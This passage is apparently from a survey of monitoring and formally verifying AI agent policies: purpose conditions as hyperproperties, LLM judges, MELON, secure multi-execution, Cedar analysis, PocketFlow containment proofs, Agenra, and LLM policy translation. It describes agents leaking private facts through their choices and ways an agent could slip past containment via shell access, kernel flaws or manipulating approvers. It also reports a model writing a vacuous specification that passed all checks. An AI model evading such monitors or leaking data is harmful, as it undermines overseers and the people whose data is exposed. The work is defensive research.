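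Clarkson and Schneider developed the general theory of such rules. A property sorts individual runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones, while a hyperproperty sorts whole systems, each treated as the set of all runs it can produce. "The mean response time in each run is under a second" is a property, but "the mean response time over all runs is under a second" is a hyperproperty, because whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are. Schneider had already proved that monitors that halt a program cannot enforce rules that compare runs.

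Pandey and colleagues write the purpose condition as a hyperproperty. Let $S$ be the set of runs the assistant can produce. For a run $t$, $\mathrm{low}(t)$ is the request and other non-private input, $\mathrm{hi}(t)$ is the private context and $\mathrm{obs}(t)$ is what the assistant discloses. The function $D$ picks out the part of the private context that the purpose allows the assistant to use, and $\alpha$ picks out the aspects of a disclosure that matter to the policy. The condition is

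$$\forall t,t'\in S:\;\bigl[\mathrm{low}(t)=\mathrm{low}(t')\,\wedge\, D(\mathrm{hi}(t))=D(\mathrm{hi}(t'))\bigr]\Rightarrow \alpha(\mathrm{obs}(t))=\alpha(\mathrm{obs}(t')).$$

In words, two runs with the same request and the same authorised view of the private context must disclose the same thing. For the assistant, $D$ gives the free and busy times without the reasons, and $\alpha$ gives the slots offered, any reason attached, the level of detail and the recipient. Choosing $D$ and $\alpha$ can take considerable judgement in a real workflow.

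Information-flow labels don't solve the problem. A tracker that follows copied data would not flag the offered slot, because the slot comes from the free times, which the assistant may disclose. A tracker that labels everything the model writes after reading the reasons would catch the leak, but it would also block all other offers.

### The proof

Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that examines one run at a time detects no violations if it never raises a false alarm. A false alarm here means flagging a run of a system that satisfies the purpose condition.

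If an assistant can produce only one run, $t$, then the only pair of runs the condition can compare is $t$ with itself. A run discloses the same thing as itself, so this assistant satisfies the condition, and flagging $t$ would be a false alarm. This is true for any run $t$, so the monitor can never flag anything.

The proof holds no matter how sophisticated the monitor is or how much it can read. A monitor with access to the whole calendar could detect both the interview and the assistant's offer of slot 11. But it would observe the same thing if the assistant always offered slot 11, in which case the offers would reveal nothing about interviews.

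The exception is when the rules leave the assistant no choice about what to send. Suppose the user adds a rule that it must offer the earliest free slot and put nothing else in the message. A monitor can check this rule in a single run. If the assistant obeys it, the free times fully determine the offer, so the reasons can't affect it. Pandey and colleagues note that the overall policy then becomes an ordinary property of single runs. But the assistant can no longer pick a later slot for a good reason, such as giving the user time for lunch.

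### Tests on judges and agents

Pandey and colleagues built AL-SYNTH to find concrete violations, using a constraint solver and no language model. The program sets up two copies of a small model of the agent and requires them to have the same request and authorised view. It then searches for the shortest runs in which every action is permitted but the two copies' disclosures differ. In the smallest scheduling case, the agent collects the calendar data, aggregates them and reports a slot. AL-SYNTH's results matched those of an exhaustive search for all 72 combinations of eight types of failure and nine levels of monitoring. The models were small enough to search completely, so the match gives little indication of how well the method would work on a large workflow.

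The next experiment gave the scheduling case to nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model judged ten versions of the case three times, for 30 trials. When the models judged one action at a time, eight never blocked anything. Kimi-K2.6 blocked an action in three trials, but also in one of 30 trials with no leak. All nine blocked an obvious violation, an email forwarded to an outsider, every time. When the models saw both runs together, eight flagged the leak in all 30 trials, and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17.

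The experiment is consistent with the theorem, and Llama's result shows that a judge can miss a difference even when its input contains it. Pandey and colleagues do not report how often the models flagged pairs of runs without a leak, so the score of 30 out of 30 could partly reflect a tendency to flag any pair.

None of this establishes that agents leak in this way. In an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent refused an injected instruction to forward a document in all ten trials, and stayed within a narrow permission to share data in another ten. The audit also found no leak in 80 scheduling trials that kept the free times the same and changed only the hidden reason, though the true rate could still be as high as 3.7%. The first analysis had reported a leak because its program counted a particular word in the replies, even though the slots offered were identical. The finding therefore depends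 heavily on the choice of $\alpha$.

Other agents do leak secrets through their choices. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, as web-browsing agents. In one task, the agent reads a trade union's membership list and later registers the user for an event on another site. It can register the user through the union or as an individual, and the user has told it not to reveal personal details. Across 20 such scenarios, agents chose the option that matched the secret they had read in 61.1% of 7,630 sessions. They chose the neutral option in 31.2%, compared with 87.2% when they had not seen the secret. Even among agents that had noted they must not share the information, 56.7% revealed it.

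The two results are compatible. The web pages in *AgentTell* had options that named the secret, so the matching one looked helpful. A hidden interview gives the assistant no similar reason to prefer slot 11.

### Accepting some false alarms

The theorem applies only to monitors that never raise a false alarm. A monitor could stop all these leaks by blocking every disclosure once the agent has read private context. But the scheduling assistant has to read the calendar before it can offer a time, so this rule would make the assistant useless.

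Less drastic rules can work when the leak is visible. In the union example, a monitor with access to the user's affiliation could block any choice that names it. This would sometimes block an agent that chose the option by coincidence, but that seems to be rare, since agents picked a given option only 1.2% of the time when the secret was something else. The monitor would need a list of the private facts and the choices that reveal them.

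Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, calculates how well any monitor of single runs can do. Xu's example is a service with several customers that might put one customer's data into a reply to another. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of leaks a monitor blocks and the share of clean replies it approves. For any monitor $M$,

$$\mathrm{BA}(M)\le \tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1),$$

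where $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the distributions of clean and leaking replies. The total variation distance, TV, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If a stranger's delivery address looks just like the customer's own, the monitor can only guess. If the reply gives "O+" as a delivery address, a perfect score is possible. Nine language models averaged only 60.9% on such obvious mismatches, while a 20-line program scored 100%.

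### Comparing runs

Alternatively, the monitor can obtain a second run to compare with the first. In Xu's experiment, the system repeated the request with another customer's data changed. Models that saw both replies reached 90.0% balanced accuracy with an explicit rule for comparing them and 65.8% without one. Models asked to imagine the second run reached 50.4%, no better than guessing, because the imagined value matched the real one only 1.2% of the time.

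The comparison rule must specify which differences count. When Xu told the models to compare only the requested value, they caught 99.7% of leaks in that value but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. When they compared everything, they caught 90.4% of leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of clean traffic, because harmless wording varies between runs.

Some defences against prompt injection already compare runs. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. If the agent makes the same tool call, the call probably came from text the agent had read, and MELON blocks it. Combined with an extra prompt, the method cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o to 0.32% in AgentDojo, while the agent still completed 68.72% of its tasks. MELON tests whether a call depends on the user's request, whereas a purpose monitor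 would have to test whether it depends on private context. The second run must not repeat real effects, or a refund would be paid twice. *AgentSentry* (2026) uses replays without side effects for this reason.

A monitor could instead compare runs that happen in normal use. But a calendar rarely has the same free times twice for different reasons, so suitable pairs would be scarce. This approach also has a theoretical limit. *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for enforcing rules on a fixed number of parallel runs, but shows that enforcement is undecidable in general when runs arrive one after another without limit.

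### Agents that behave randomly

Language models usually choose their output partly at random, which makes even two runs inconclusive. Suppose an assistant tosses a coin between slots 10 and 11 and ignores the reasons completely. It will sometimes offer different slots in the two worlds, which breaks the purpose condition as written, although it reveals nothing. The right condition for a random agent concerns probabilities. Let $Y$ be the policy-relevant disclosure and $H$ the private context outside the authorised view. Then $Y$ must be independent of $H$ once the request and the authorised view are known:

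$$Y\perp H \mid \mathrm{low},\,D(\mathrm{hi}).$$

One run isn't enough to tell whether this holds. If the assistant offers slot 11 when there is an interview, it may have chosen the slot by coin toss, or it may offer slot 11 only before interviews. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor with one observation must be wrong about one of these two agents. More runs reduce the uncertainty but never remove it, because an agent that leaks slightly and a safe one can produce almost the same samples.

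Xu shows that if the private fact changes the distribution of replies by $\varepsilon$, detecting the change takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs under each condition. If an interview raises the chance of slot 11 from 50% to 60%, that means roughly a hundred runs with an interview and a hundred without. For a rise from 50% to 51%, it means roughly ten thousand of each. An auditor can run such tests before a company uses the agent, but a monitor can't run them before every message.

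Controlling the randomness makes the comparison much stronger. *CascadeLedger* (2026) replays a system with the same random seed and changes one hidden field at a time, so any difference in the system's actions must come from that field. Companies that use a model hosted by another firm often lack this control. Shahriar and colleagues warn that hosted models can give different outputs even at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

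### Running one copy per security level

A system can also prevent the leak without having to detect it. Devriese and Piessens, in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution*, proposed running a program once for each security level. With two levels, the public copy receives default values in place of private inputs, and only this copy can produce public output. The private copy receives everything but can produce only private output. In the notation of *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020),

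$$\mathrm{ME}[p](x)=\bigcup_{\ell\in\mathcal L} p(x{\downarrow}\ell)@\ell.$$

Here $p$ is the program, $x{\downarrow}\ell$ is the input with everything above level $\ell$ removed, and $@\ell$ marks the output for level $\ell$. Public output cannot depend on private input, because the copy of the program that produced it never received that input.

Devriese and Piessens also proved that if a program's public output never depended on private input, and the program finishes, the method doesn't change its output. A program that would have leaked private input still runs, but its public output uses the default values. This doesn't contradict the theorem about monitors, because the method changes what the program can read instead of checking what it did.

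For the scheduling assistant, trusted software would first reduce the calendar to free and busy times. One copy of the agent would read this version and write to colleagues. A second copy could read the full calendar and write private notes to the user, such as a reminder to prepare for the interview. The first copy can't see that the user has an interview, so it can't deliberately avoid offering the slot just before it, even if the user would want it to. The two copies might also disagree about which slot to offer, so the second should receive the first's message as input.

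Running two copies takes more time and memory. In tests on JavaScript programs, running them one after the other usually at least doubled the time. Running them in parallel on two processor cores added 2% to 25% to the time in most tests, but increased memory use by 50% to 100%. An agent would also need extra model calls. Actions that return a result, such as a refund that produces a receipt number, must run only once, with the private copy reusing the result. Devriese and Piessens saw no fundamental obstacle to using the method on programs that behave randomly, but their proofs cover only deterministic ones.

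### Which everyday rules are affected

Most of the shop's rules don't have this problem, because a monitor with a complete record of what happened can find every violation of them. This includes the daily refund cap, even though it covers many conversations, because the monitor can use the payment ledger to check the whole day as one run. But a purpose rule depends on what the agent would have done if a private fact had been different, which a ledger doesn't record.

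| Rule | Evidence of a violation |
|---|---|
| Send order details only to the customer | One message and its recipient |
| Refund no more than $500 a day | The day's payments |
| Check the customer's identity before a refund | The order of events in one run |
| Don't let the reasons for busy times affect the slots offered | Runs with the same free times but different reasons |
| Use a customer's address for delivery, not to decide compensation | Cases that differ only in the address |

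The last rule might matter to Mei Davis if her water bottle arrived broken and the agent could offer her up to $10 as an apology. An offer of $5 is within the limit, but the conversation wouldn't show whether her neighbourhood had influenced the amount. To prevent this, the shop could make every offer $5, or let a copy of the agent that never receives her address decide the amount.

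## Machine-checked proofs of policies and enforcement software

Even when a monitor can enforce a rule, the rule may be wrong or the monitor may have a bug. Tests catch some of these errors, but a proof can cover every possible request. Lean and Dafny, programming languages built for this purpose, check each step of a proof mechanically, so somebody still has to read the statement being proved, but nobody has to trust the person or language model that wrote the proof.

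An agent's owner might want proofs of three things, none of which implies the others. A proof about the policy could show that the shop's rules never allow a refund to a stranger. A proof about the evaluator, the program that applies the rules to each request, could show that its answers always agree with the rules. A proof about the surrounding software could show that no refund leaves the shop unless the evaluator has allowed it.

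### Questions about every possible request

Suppose a company has two Cedar rules about payments. The first lets the finance team approve them, and the second lets people do anything with a payment they created:

```
permit (principal in Team::"finance",
        action == Action::"approve", resource);
permit (principal, action, resource)
when { resource.owner == principal };
```

Can anyone outside finance ever approve a payment? An auditor could try a few employees. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a tool that covers all of them at once by turning the rules into a formula. Let $p$ be the person, $a$ the action and $r$ the payment, and let $F(p)$ mean that $p$ is in the finance team. Someone outside finance can approve a payment exactly when this formula has a solution:

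$$a=\mathrm{approve}\;\wedge\;\neg F(p)\;\wedge\;\bigl[(a=\mathrm{approve}\wedge F(p))\;\vee\;\mathrm{owner}(r)=p\bigr].$$

The square brackets contain the two rules, either of which is enough for permission. The finance rule requires $F(p)$, which the formula excludes, but the ownership rule can still be satisfied. An SMT solver would therefore return an example, such as Sam from marketing approving a payment that Sam created.

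The company could fix this with a forbid rule that blocks approvals by anyone outside finance. The formula would then require $p$ to be both inside and outside the team, and the solver would report that no solution exists. Because forbid rules override permit rules, no permit rule added later can change that result. But the solver checks only the rules, so if an administrator adds Sam to the finance team by mistake, Sam can approve payments.

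The same method exposes a gap in the shop's refund rule, which allows a refund if the amount is positive and `paidToday` plus the amount is at most 500. No single refund should exceed $500, but a solver would find that the rule allows one of $1,400 when `paidToday` is −1,000. If the schema defines `paidToday` only as an integer, the solver has to consider negative values. The payment ledger should never produce a negative total, but it could if a refund were cancelled the next day and the cancellation recorded as a negative amount. Adding the condition `context.paidToday >= 0` prevents any single refund above $500, whatever the input.

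Group membership makes the translation harder because teams can contain other teams, and the analysis has to cover every possible arrangement. The formula therefore treats membership as an unknown function that the solver can fill in. Without further conditions, the solver could put two teams inside each other, which Cedar does not allow, and report a problem that can never happen. Excluding such loops for all possible teams can make the solver time out or fail to reach an answer, so Cutler and colleagues exclude them only among the finite set of people, groups and resources that the policy refers to.

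They proved their translation correct on paper. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) gives a proof in Lean that covers the whole Cedar language, and adds a method for turning the solver's answer back into a valid Cedar example. In one case, a rule lets all users of a learning platform take introductory computer science courses, and the analysis checks whether the rule denies everybody. The solver returns a counterexample, a course called "Lean 101", but also places the category "All" inside itself, which is invalid in Cedar. SymCert keeps the solver's memberships for everything the rule refers to and gives everything else no parent groups. This removes the loop without changing what the rule decides.

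Torlak proved that analyses built this way are sound and complete. Soundness means that if the analysis finds no counterexample, none exists. Completeness means that every counterexample it reports could really occur. Both theorems assume that the solver is correct.

The framework took 663 hours to build, including 505 hours on proofs. After that, programming five analyses for an AWS service and proving them correct took one working day. Typical queries on eight published example applications took less than 40 milliseconds to solve, and the tool found redundant or overshadowed rules in three of the applications.

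Amazon had used solvers to analyse access rules before Cedar. In 2018 its researchers described Zelkova, a tool that analyses the rules controlling access to AWS's own services. Zelkova now runs about a billion times a day, according to Torlak. The language it analyses is simpler than Cedar and has no nested groups. Zelkova is sound but not complete, so an administrator can rely on it when it finds no problem, but a problem it reports may not be real. Zelkova also has no machine-checked proof, though Torlak thinks the same approach would work for it.

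### Proofs and tests of Cedar's evaluator

The finance rules protect the company only if the evaluator applies them correctly. *How We Built Cedar* describes a 1,673-line model of Cedar in Lean and proofs that the model has seven properties. Four concern how Cedar combines rules, including default deny and the priority of forbid rules. The other three are that the shortcut for selecting relevant rules never changes a decision, that a rule that passes the validator never causes a type error, and that every function terminates.

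Companies run a separate program, about 15,700 lines of Rust, which AWS has not proved correct. The developers considered running the Lean code instead, but few programmers know Lean, Lean lacks many libraries, and faults in the C code it generates would be hard to trace. They also judged that tools for proving Rust programs correct were not yet good enough. Instead, they run the Lean and Rust programs on millions of random policies and requests and check for different answers. They test each part of the system this way for six hours every day.

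The proofs revealed four bugs in Cedar's validator, and the random tests found 21 more in various components. In one case, the Rust program accepted an IP address format that the model rejected. Sometimes the model was wrong, such as when it rejected the valid address "::".

The tests also missed some bugs. The Rust evaluator once handled the `in` operator incorrectly, and the random tests never generated a request that exposed the bug. The finance rule depends on this operator, so a solver could have proved that only the finance team could approve payments while the evaluator let someone else approve them. The developers fixed the bug before they released Cedar's code. The proofs connect the analysis to the Lean model, but only tests connect the model to the Rust program. The analysis service is also a Rust version of the Lean analysis, and AWS tests it daily against the original. AWS therefore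 overstates the proofs when it says they ensure that analysis results exactly match behaviour in production.

Other bugs occur outside the evaluator. One was in a package that connects Cedar to Express, a framework for web servers. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-49473* (2026) explains that the package chose which Cedar action to check from the full web address, including the query string after the question mark. Express ignores the query string when it chooses which code to run. A caller could therefore bypass the check by changing the query string.

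CedarJava, which lets Java programs use Cedar, had two more flaws. NVD's *CVE-2026-55773*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a function that did not escape quotation marks, so input text could become part of a Cedar expression. OSV's *CVE-2026-55772* (2026) describes a flaw in how requests pass from Java to Rust, which could cause Cedar to treat a plain data record as an entity such as a user. Cedar's proofs do not cover any of this code.

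### Proving the software around the model

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves a property of an agent framework, the software that receives a model's output and carries out its actions. The safety mechanism is meant to work even if the model it controls fails.

The proof replaces the language model with a procedure that has no code inside it. This procedure is specified only to return a value of type `Action`, so Dafny must check the framework against every possible action at every step. The proof therefore applies whether the model is well-behaved, fooled by an attacker or trying to cause harm, because in each case it can only choose from the same set of actions.

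The proof compares a simple specification of what the framework may do with a detailed model of what it does. Both are state machines. In each step, a machine in state $s$ receives an action $a$, emits an event $e$ and moves to state $s'$. The event might be a file read, or "no effect" if the machine rejects the action. A policy $\Pi(s,a,e,s')$ determines whether the step is acceptable.

Let $M$ be the specification and $I$ the detailed model. The detailed model refines the specification if someone can match their states and events so that three conditions hold:

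1. The two starting states match.
2. If the machines are in matching states and $I$ takes a step on some action, $M$ can take a step on the same action, with a matching event, that leaves the machines in matching states again.
3. If the step in $M$ satisfies its policy $\Pi_M$, the matching step in $I$ satisfies its policy $\Pi_I$.

If a programmer forgets to check file names in one part of the framework, the model $I$ can emit an event for reading a forbidden file. If the specification allows no such event, the second condition fails and Dafny rejects the proof.

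The soundness theorem says that if every step of $M$ satisfies $\Pi_M$ for every sequence of actions, and $I$ refines $M$, then

$$\Pi_I(s_i,a_i,e_i,s_{i+1})\quad\text{for every step } i \text{ of every run of } I.$$

To prove this, we feed the actions of any run of $I$ to $M$ one at a time. The first two conditions guarantee that $M$ can always follow with a matching step. Each of those steps satisfies $\Pi_M$, so by the third condition each step of $I$ satisfies $\Pi_I$. The proof does not depend on how the model chose its actions.

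A corollary extends the result to the deployed system. If every effect that the running software has on the outside world corresponds to an event in $I$, then every such effect satisfies the policy. Moon and Varshney call this assumption "effect exclusivity", which is another name for complete mediation.

They applied the method to PocketFlow, a small framework in which an agent moves through a graph of steps. They verified the loop that chooses and runs the next step, using an interface with four types of action. The policy has three rules:

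- The agent may read files only inside its workspace folder.
- It may call only tools on an approved list.
- It may not exceed a fixed number of steps.

Dafny checked each path through the graph in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds, then translated the verified code into Python. In tests that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, the Python program recorded only permitted events.

These rules are much weaker than the shop's. The first, as the theorem states it, requires a file's path to start with the name of the workspace folder. If that is a plain text comparison, `/work/../private/keys` satisfies it for a workspace called `/work`, even though the two dots lead out of the folder. The second rule checks a tool's name but not its arguments, so if the approved list included a refund tool, the agent could refund Mei Davis's order to a stranger and the proof would still hold.

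### A rule that constrained nothing

Language models wrote the specifications and proofs for PocketFlow. Dafny rejects incorrect proofs, so a model's mistakes in a proof only waste time. A bad specification is more dangerous, because Dafny can correctly prove a statement that provides no protection.

Moon and Varshney hid the framework's code from the model that wrote the safety property, so the model could not simply restate the code's existing behaviour as the policy. Each specification also had to pass three tests before the final proof. It had to be valid Dafny, its proof had to fail when most of the content was removed, and the proof had to fail when another model put a plausible error into it.

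To measure the effect of the first precaution, they also ran the process with the code visible. One test agent could read documents only from an approved list. The template for writing specifications had no place to record documents, only a list of tool calls, $T$, and a set of approved tools, $A$. The model that saw the code noticed the mismatch and left $T$ empty throughout. The safety rule was

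$$\forall j<|T|:\;T_j\in A,$$

which is true of an empty list. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed all three tests, but nothing in it restricted which documents the agent could read.

A statement is vacuous if it is true only because it never applies to anything. The model that could not see the code avoided this problem by recording each document as if it were a tool call, so the rule did restrict the documents. The three tests did not detect the vacuous version because they covered a different part of the proof. Moon and Varshney propose another test to check that every list a safety rule refers to can contain at least one item.

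Cedar's analysis checks policies for a related mistake. In an example from AWS, a refund rule requires the customer's membership tier to be both gold and platinum, because its author wrote "and" instead of "or". The rule can never allow anything, so a claim that it never allows a refund to a stranger would be true only because it never allows one to anyone, including Mei.

### When the policy changes

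When a company edits rules it has already proved something about, Cedar's analysis can compare the old and new versions. In another example from AWS, a developer splits one rule of a photo-sharing service into three and adds a ban on access to private files. The analysis reports that the new version is less permissive, because the ban also stops people from opening their own private photos.

This comparison considers one request at a time, which is enough for Cedar, which keeps no state between requests, but not for permissions that an agent can use up. *Agenra* presents a policy language and monitor for such permissions. In its example, the first permission in a list allows one deletion of file B, and the second allows one deletion of file A. The monitor searches the list in order and uses the first permission that fits.

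Now suppose someone widens the first permission so that it covers either file.

| Agent's calls | Original permissions | After widening the first |
|---|---|---|
| Delete A, then B | Both allowed | B blocked |
| Delete B, then A | Both allowed | Both allowed |
| Delete A, then A again | Second blocked | Both allowed |

After the change, deleting A uses up the first permission, so no permission is left for deleting B. The agent can also delete A twice, once under each permission. The edit breaks a legitimate task and allows a forbidden one, even though every call the old policy allowed at the start of a task is still allowed at that point. A test that deletes B and then A would still pass.

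A better way of choosing permissions would not solve this in general. Suppose one permission covers A or B and another covers A or C, each for a single use. Some tasks need A and then B, and others need A and then C. When the agent requests A, the monitor has to use up one of the permissions before the next request arrives, and either choice makes one kind of task impossible.

Agenra therefore checks whether an edited policy still allows every sequence of calls that the old policy allowed. The PocketFlow proof uses a similar method in the other direction, showing that the framework can do nothing that the specification does not allow.

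Raising a usage limit is the simplest case. Let $u_k$ be the number of uses left on permission $k$ under the old policy and $v_k$ the number under the new one, with $v_k\ge u_k$ for every $k$ at the start. Suppose the old policy allows a call and charges it to permission $j$. Then $v_j\ge u_j>0$, so the new policy also has a permission for the call, and it charges either $j$ or some earlier permission $k$. If it charges $j$, both counts fall by one. If it charges $k$, then $u_k=0$, because otherwise the old policy would have charged $k$ too. So $v_k$ is still at least $u_k$ after the charge. The new policy therefore never has fewer uses left on any permission than the old one, and it never refuses a call that the old one allowed.

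It is also safe in this sense to add a permission to the end of the list, or to swap two neighbouring permissions that never cover the same call. For other edits, Agenra can propose a way of matching the old and new counts, and Lean then checks the proposal. All of these proofs assume that the agent makes one call at a time and that the tools return the same results under both policies.

The researchers tested Agenra on 51 edits that they wrote themselves, including all 24 orderings of a list of four permissions. Agenra certified all 21 edits that preserved every task and none of the other 30. For each of those 30, the researchers confirmed the lost task by running it. Agenra also certified a real edit, in which Dyad, an open-source tool for building apps, raised its free message limit from five to ten. Agenra did not match Dyad exactly, because Dyad returns a use when a message fails and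 Agenra does not. The results show that the method can tell edits that preserve every task from those that do not, but not how often it would succeed on the edits companies make.

An edit can preserve every task and still be unsafe. In Agenra's main example, an agent may send a public summary of a private report to Alice once. Raising the limit on address lookups from one to two is useful because the agent can check the address again. Raising the limit on sending from one to two also preserves every task, so Agenra certifies it. But the agent can then send the summary twice if a reviewer approves each message, even though the task allowed it to be sent only once.

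To catch this, Agenra has a second tool that searches all runs up to a given length for a forbidden result. It also looks for a useful result and labels the policy "vacuous" if it finds neither. With the limit at one message, the search found no violation in any run of up to eight events. With the limit at two, it found the second message. The search only suits small workflows because the number of possibilities grows fast. It took less than a second for six events and 154 seconds for eight.

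Neither tool can supply a rule that the author forgot. The first version of the report policy required the message to be public but did not require its text to come from the program that makes the summary. In trials with live agents, five attempted messages took their text from elsewhere, and the first policy would have allowed them all. A new rule requiring the text to come from the summary program blocks them. With that rule alone, the agent could still run an attacker's text through the program and send the result, so a further rule restricts the program's input.

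### What each proof takes on trust

Cedar, PocketFlow and Agenra connect their proofs to the running software in different ways. Cedar's developers test a separate Rust program against the proved model. For PocketFlow, Moon and Varshney compile verified Dafny code into Python. Agenra's monitor runs the proved Lean functions directly, so there is no second program to check against them, although Python code still passes calls to those functions and runs the tools. In tests with three to five calls, the Lean version took 1.3 to 3.0 milliseconds in total, up to about twice as long as a Python version. That delay is tiny compared with a language model's response time, so ease of maintenance is a stronger reason than speed to choose Cedar's approach.

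| Proof | What the machine checked | What remains in the trusted base |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar's policy analysis | The formulas match the rules, and reported counterexamples can occur | The solver, the code that sends it formulas, the Rust version in production, and data that match the schema |
| Cedar's evaluator | Seven properties of the Lean model | The Rust evaluator and parser, the software that calls them, and the facts it supplies |
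| PocketFlow | The modelled loop emits only permitted events for any sequence of typed actions | The three rules, the parser that turns model output into typed actions, Dafny's compiler, and the absence of other routes to the outside |
| Agenra | Functions that run in the monitor, and certificates for policy edits | The Python code around them, the tools' declared effects, data labels, address lookups, reviewers, and Lean's compiler |

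All four also depend on the proof checker and on a policy that matches its owner's intent, but none includes the language model in the trusted base.

### Whether the guarantee depends on the model's ability

Moon and Varshney say that their guarantee holds however capable the model is. This is correct for the theorem they prove, because it covers every sequence of typed actions, and a more capable model can only choose a different sequence from the same set.

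A company wants a stronger guarantee, that the agent cannot cause a forbidden effect. This also requires that every route from the agent to the outside world pass through the verified interface, and that each event describe everything its action does. The policy must forbid what the company wants to prevent, and the software in the trusted base must work.

A general shell command breaks the second condition. Dafny could prove that the framework starts only approved programs, but if Python is one of them, the agent could write and run a script that reads any file on the computer. The framework would record only a "run" event, so PocketFlow's rule about the workspace folder would still be true of every "read" event. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that a general shell "collapses the guarantee" and recommend a narrow set of actions.

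An unmodelled channel breaks the first condition. Moon and Varshney's examples include Python code that calls the operating system directly, network access that the framework does not control, and kernel flaws. Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that researchers disclosed in April 2026, had existed for nearly a decade and let ordinary programs gain administrator privileges. The theorem would still hold if an agent exploited such a flaw, because the agent's actions would be outside the model. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running a verified framework inside a sandbox.

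They also argue that the match between the specification and the running software does not weaken as models improve, since it is a property of fixed code. A better model does not add bugs to the framework, but it may be better at finding existing ones, so the chance that an agent gets around the theorem still depends on the model's ability. A stronger agent might find, during one task, an undiscovered kernel flaw that a weaker agent could work beside for years without using.

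An agent's ability also matters for harm that breaks no rule. Moon and Varshney exclude deception and manipulation from their guarantee because these depend on what the agent's words mean. If the shop's policy allows any refund that an employee approves, a persuasive agent could talk an employee into approving a bad one without any event violating the policy.

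## Tests of how accurately language models translate policies

The proofs for Cedar, PocketFlow and Agenra all assume that the policy matches what its owner wants. Owners usually state their policies in English, which a person or a language model has to translate into rules. Translation mistakes are a separate risk, because a monitor enforces a wrong rule as reliably as a right one.

In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) had a model translate 714 sentences from the requirements of health-records, course-registration and conference-management software into access-control rules. When they compared the translations with the original sentences, they found errors in 31. They also loaded the rules into the Policy Machine, an access-control system from the US standards agency NIST, which gave the expected answer to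 all 390 test requests. The expected answers came from the translated rules, so this second test didn't measure whether the translations matched the original sentences.

### Typical errors

An incorrect rule can still be valid code. The examples below come from *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) and *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026).

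| Error | Requirement in English | Generated rule |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted condition | Someone may see records "for their team" | The person may see every team's records |
| Invented entity | The wording hints at departments, which the application does not record | The rule reads a department field that does not exist |
| Wrong scope | "The assigned nurse" may do something | Any nurse may do it |
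| Ambiguity settled silently | After a sentence about band members, the producer "may also download any track" | The model picks one of two readings and asks nobody |

In the last example, "also" could mean that the producer may download too, or that only a band member who is also the producer may download. An invented field disables a rule in Rego, much as missing data does in Cedar. This is most dangerous when the rule is a prohibition.

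Models also leave out prohibitions. Given "nurses are not allowed to change prescriptions", a model may write only a default denial. That stops nurses from changing prescriptions until somebody adds a rule that lets all medical staff edit records. An explicit prohibition is meant to keep blocking nurses even after such a rule is added.

### What the scores measure

Habib and colleagues' data includes the sentence "patients can view their upcoming appointments". Suppose a model translates this into a rule that lets patients view appointments. The rule is wrong because it also covers past appointments. Yet it compiles, and it passes one test in which a patient opens an appointment and another in which a visitor tries to and fails. It could even match the reference answer word for word, because the annotator recorded the resource simply as "appointment". A rule can therefore score high on any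 of the first three measures and still have the wrong meaning.

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Prose2Policy (P2P)*, measured whether generated rules compile and pass tests. Their system received 485 access-control statements from ACRE, a research dataset. It accepted 389 as policies and produced Rego that compiled for 371 of those (95.3%). The system also generated the tests. Of the 371 compiled policies, 305 (82.2%) passed tests of requests they should allow, and 98.9% passed tests of requests they should deny. The 305 policies represent 63% of the original statements.

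A high score for denials is easy to achieve because a rule that never allows anything passes every such test. The score for permissions depends heavily on how the tests are written. When a fixed procedure generated them instead of a language model, only 62.1% of policies passed. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy attribute most failures to the tests and, if they are right, the score is weak evidence of how accurate the rules are.

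Their structured-decomposition study compared an improved version of this system with a single prompt to the same Claude model. The system has the model extract the parts of each statement, such as the subject, the action and any condition. It then checks these parts against a list of valid names before having the model write Rego. A translation counted as correct if it compiled and passed a style checker and both kinds of test. Of 372 statements, the system translated 50.3% correctly and the single prompt 15.3%.

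Most of that gap comes from statements for which the single prompt returned no rule. It produced rules for 77 statements, while the system produced rules for 206. On the 77 that both translated, the scores were 90.9% and 74.0%. The system included the ownership condition in all five policies that needed one, while the single prompt did so in two. Five policies is a very small sample. The system also looks for ownership wording and sends back any rule without a matching condition, so its perfect score partly measures whether that check worked. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy say that meeting their definition of correctness does not show that a rule means the same as the statement.

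### Comparison with an independent policy

Vatsa and colleagues used a stricter measure, checking whether the generated policy allows exactly the same requests as a reference policy. Their system, AutoCedar, first builds a set of formal conditions that the policy must meet. A model writes a small condition for each requirement, and a reviewer, either a person or another model, approves it. If the document doesn't make clear whether a list of permitted cases is complete, the system asks the reviewer.

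From the approved conditions, ordinary software computes two limits for each type of request $q$. The floor $L_q$ contains the requests the policy must allow, and the ceiling $U_q$ contains every request it may allow. If $A_q(P)$ is the set of requests of that type that the policy $P$ allows, the policy must satisfy

$$L_q\subseteq A_q(P)\subseteq U_q.$$

A model then writes the policy in Cedar, and a solver looks for a request that breaks either limit. In one demonstration, Vatsa and colleagues removed a rule against downloading tracks under embargo. The solver found that the producer could download such a track, and the system prompted the model to tighten the policy without letting it change the target.

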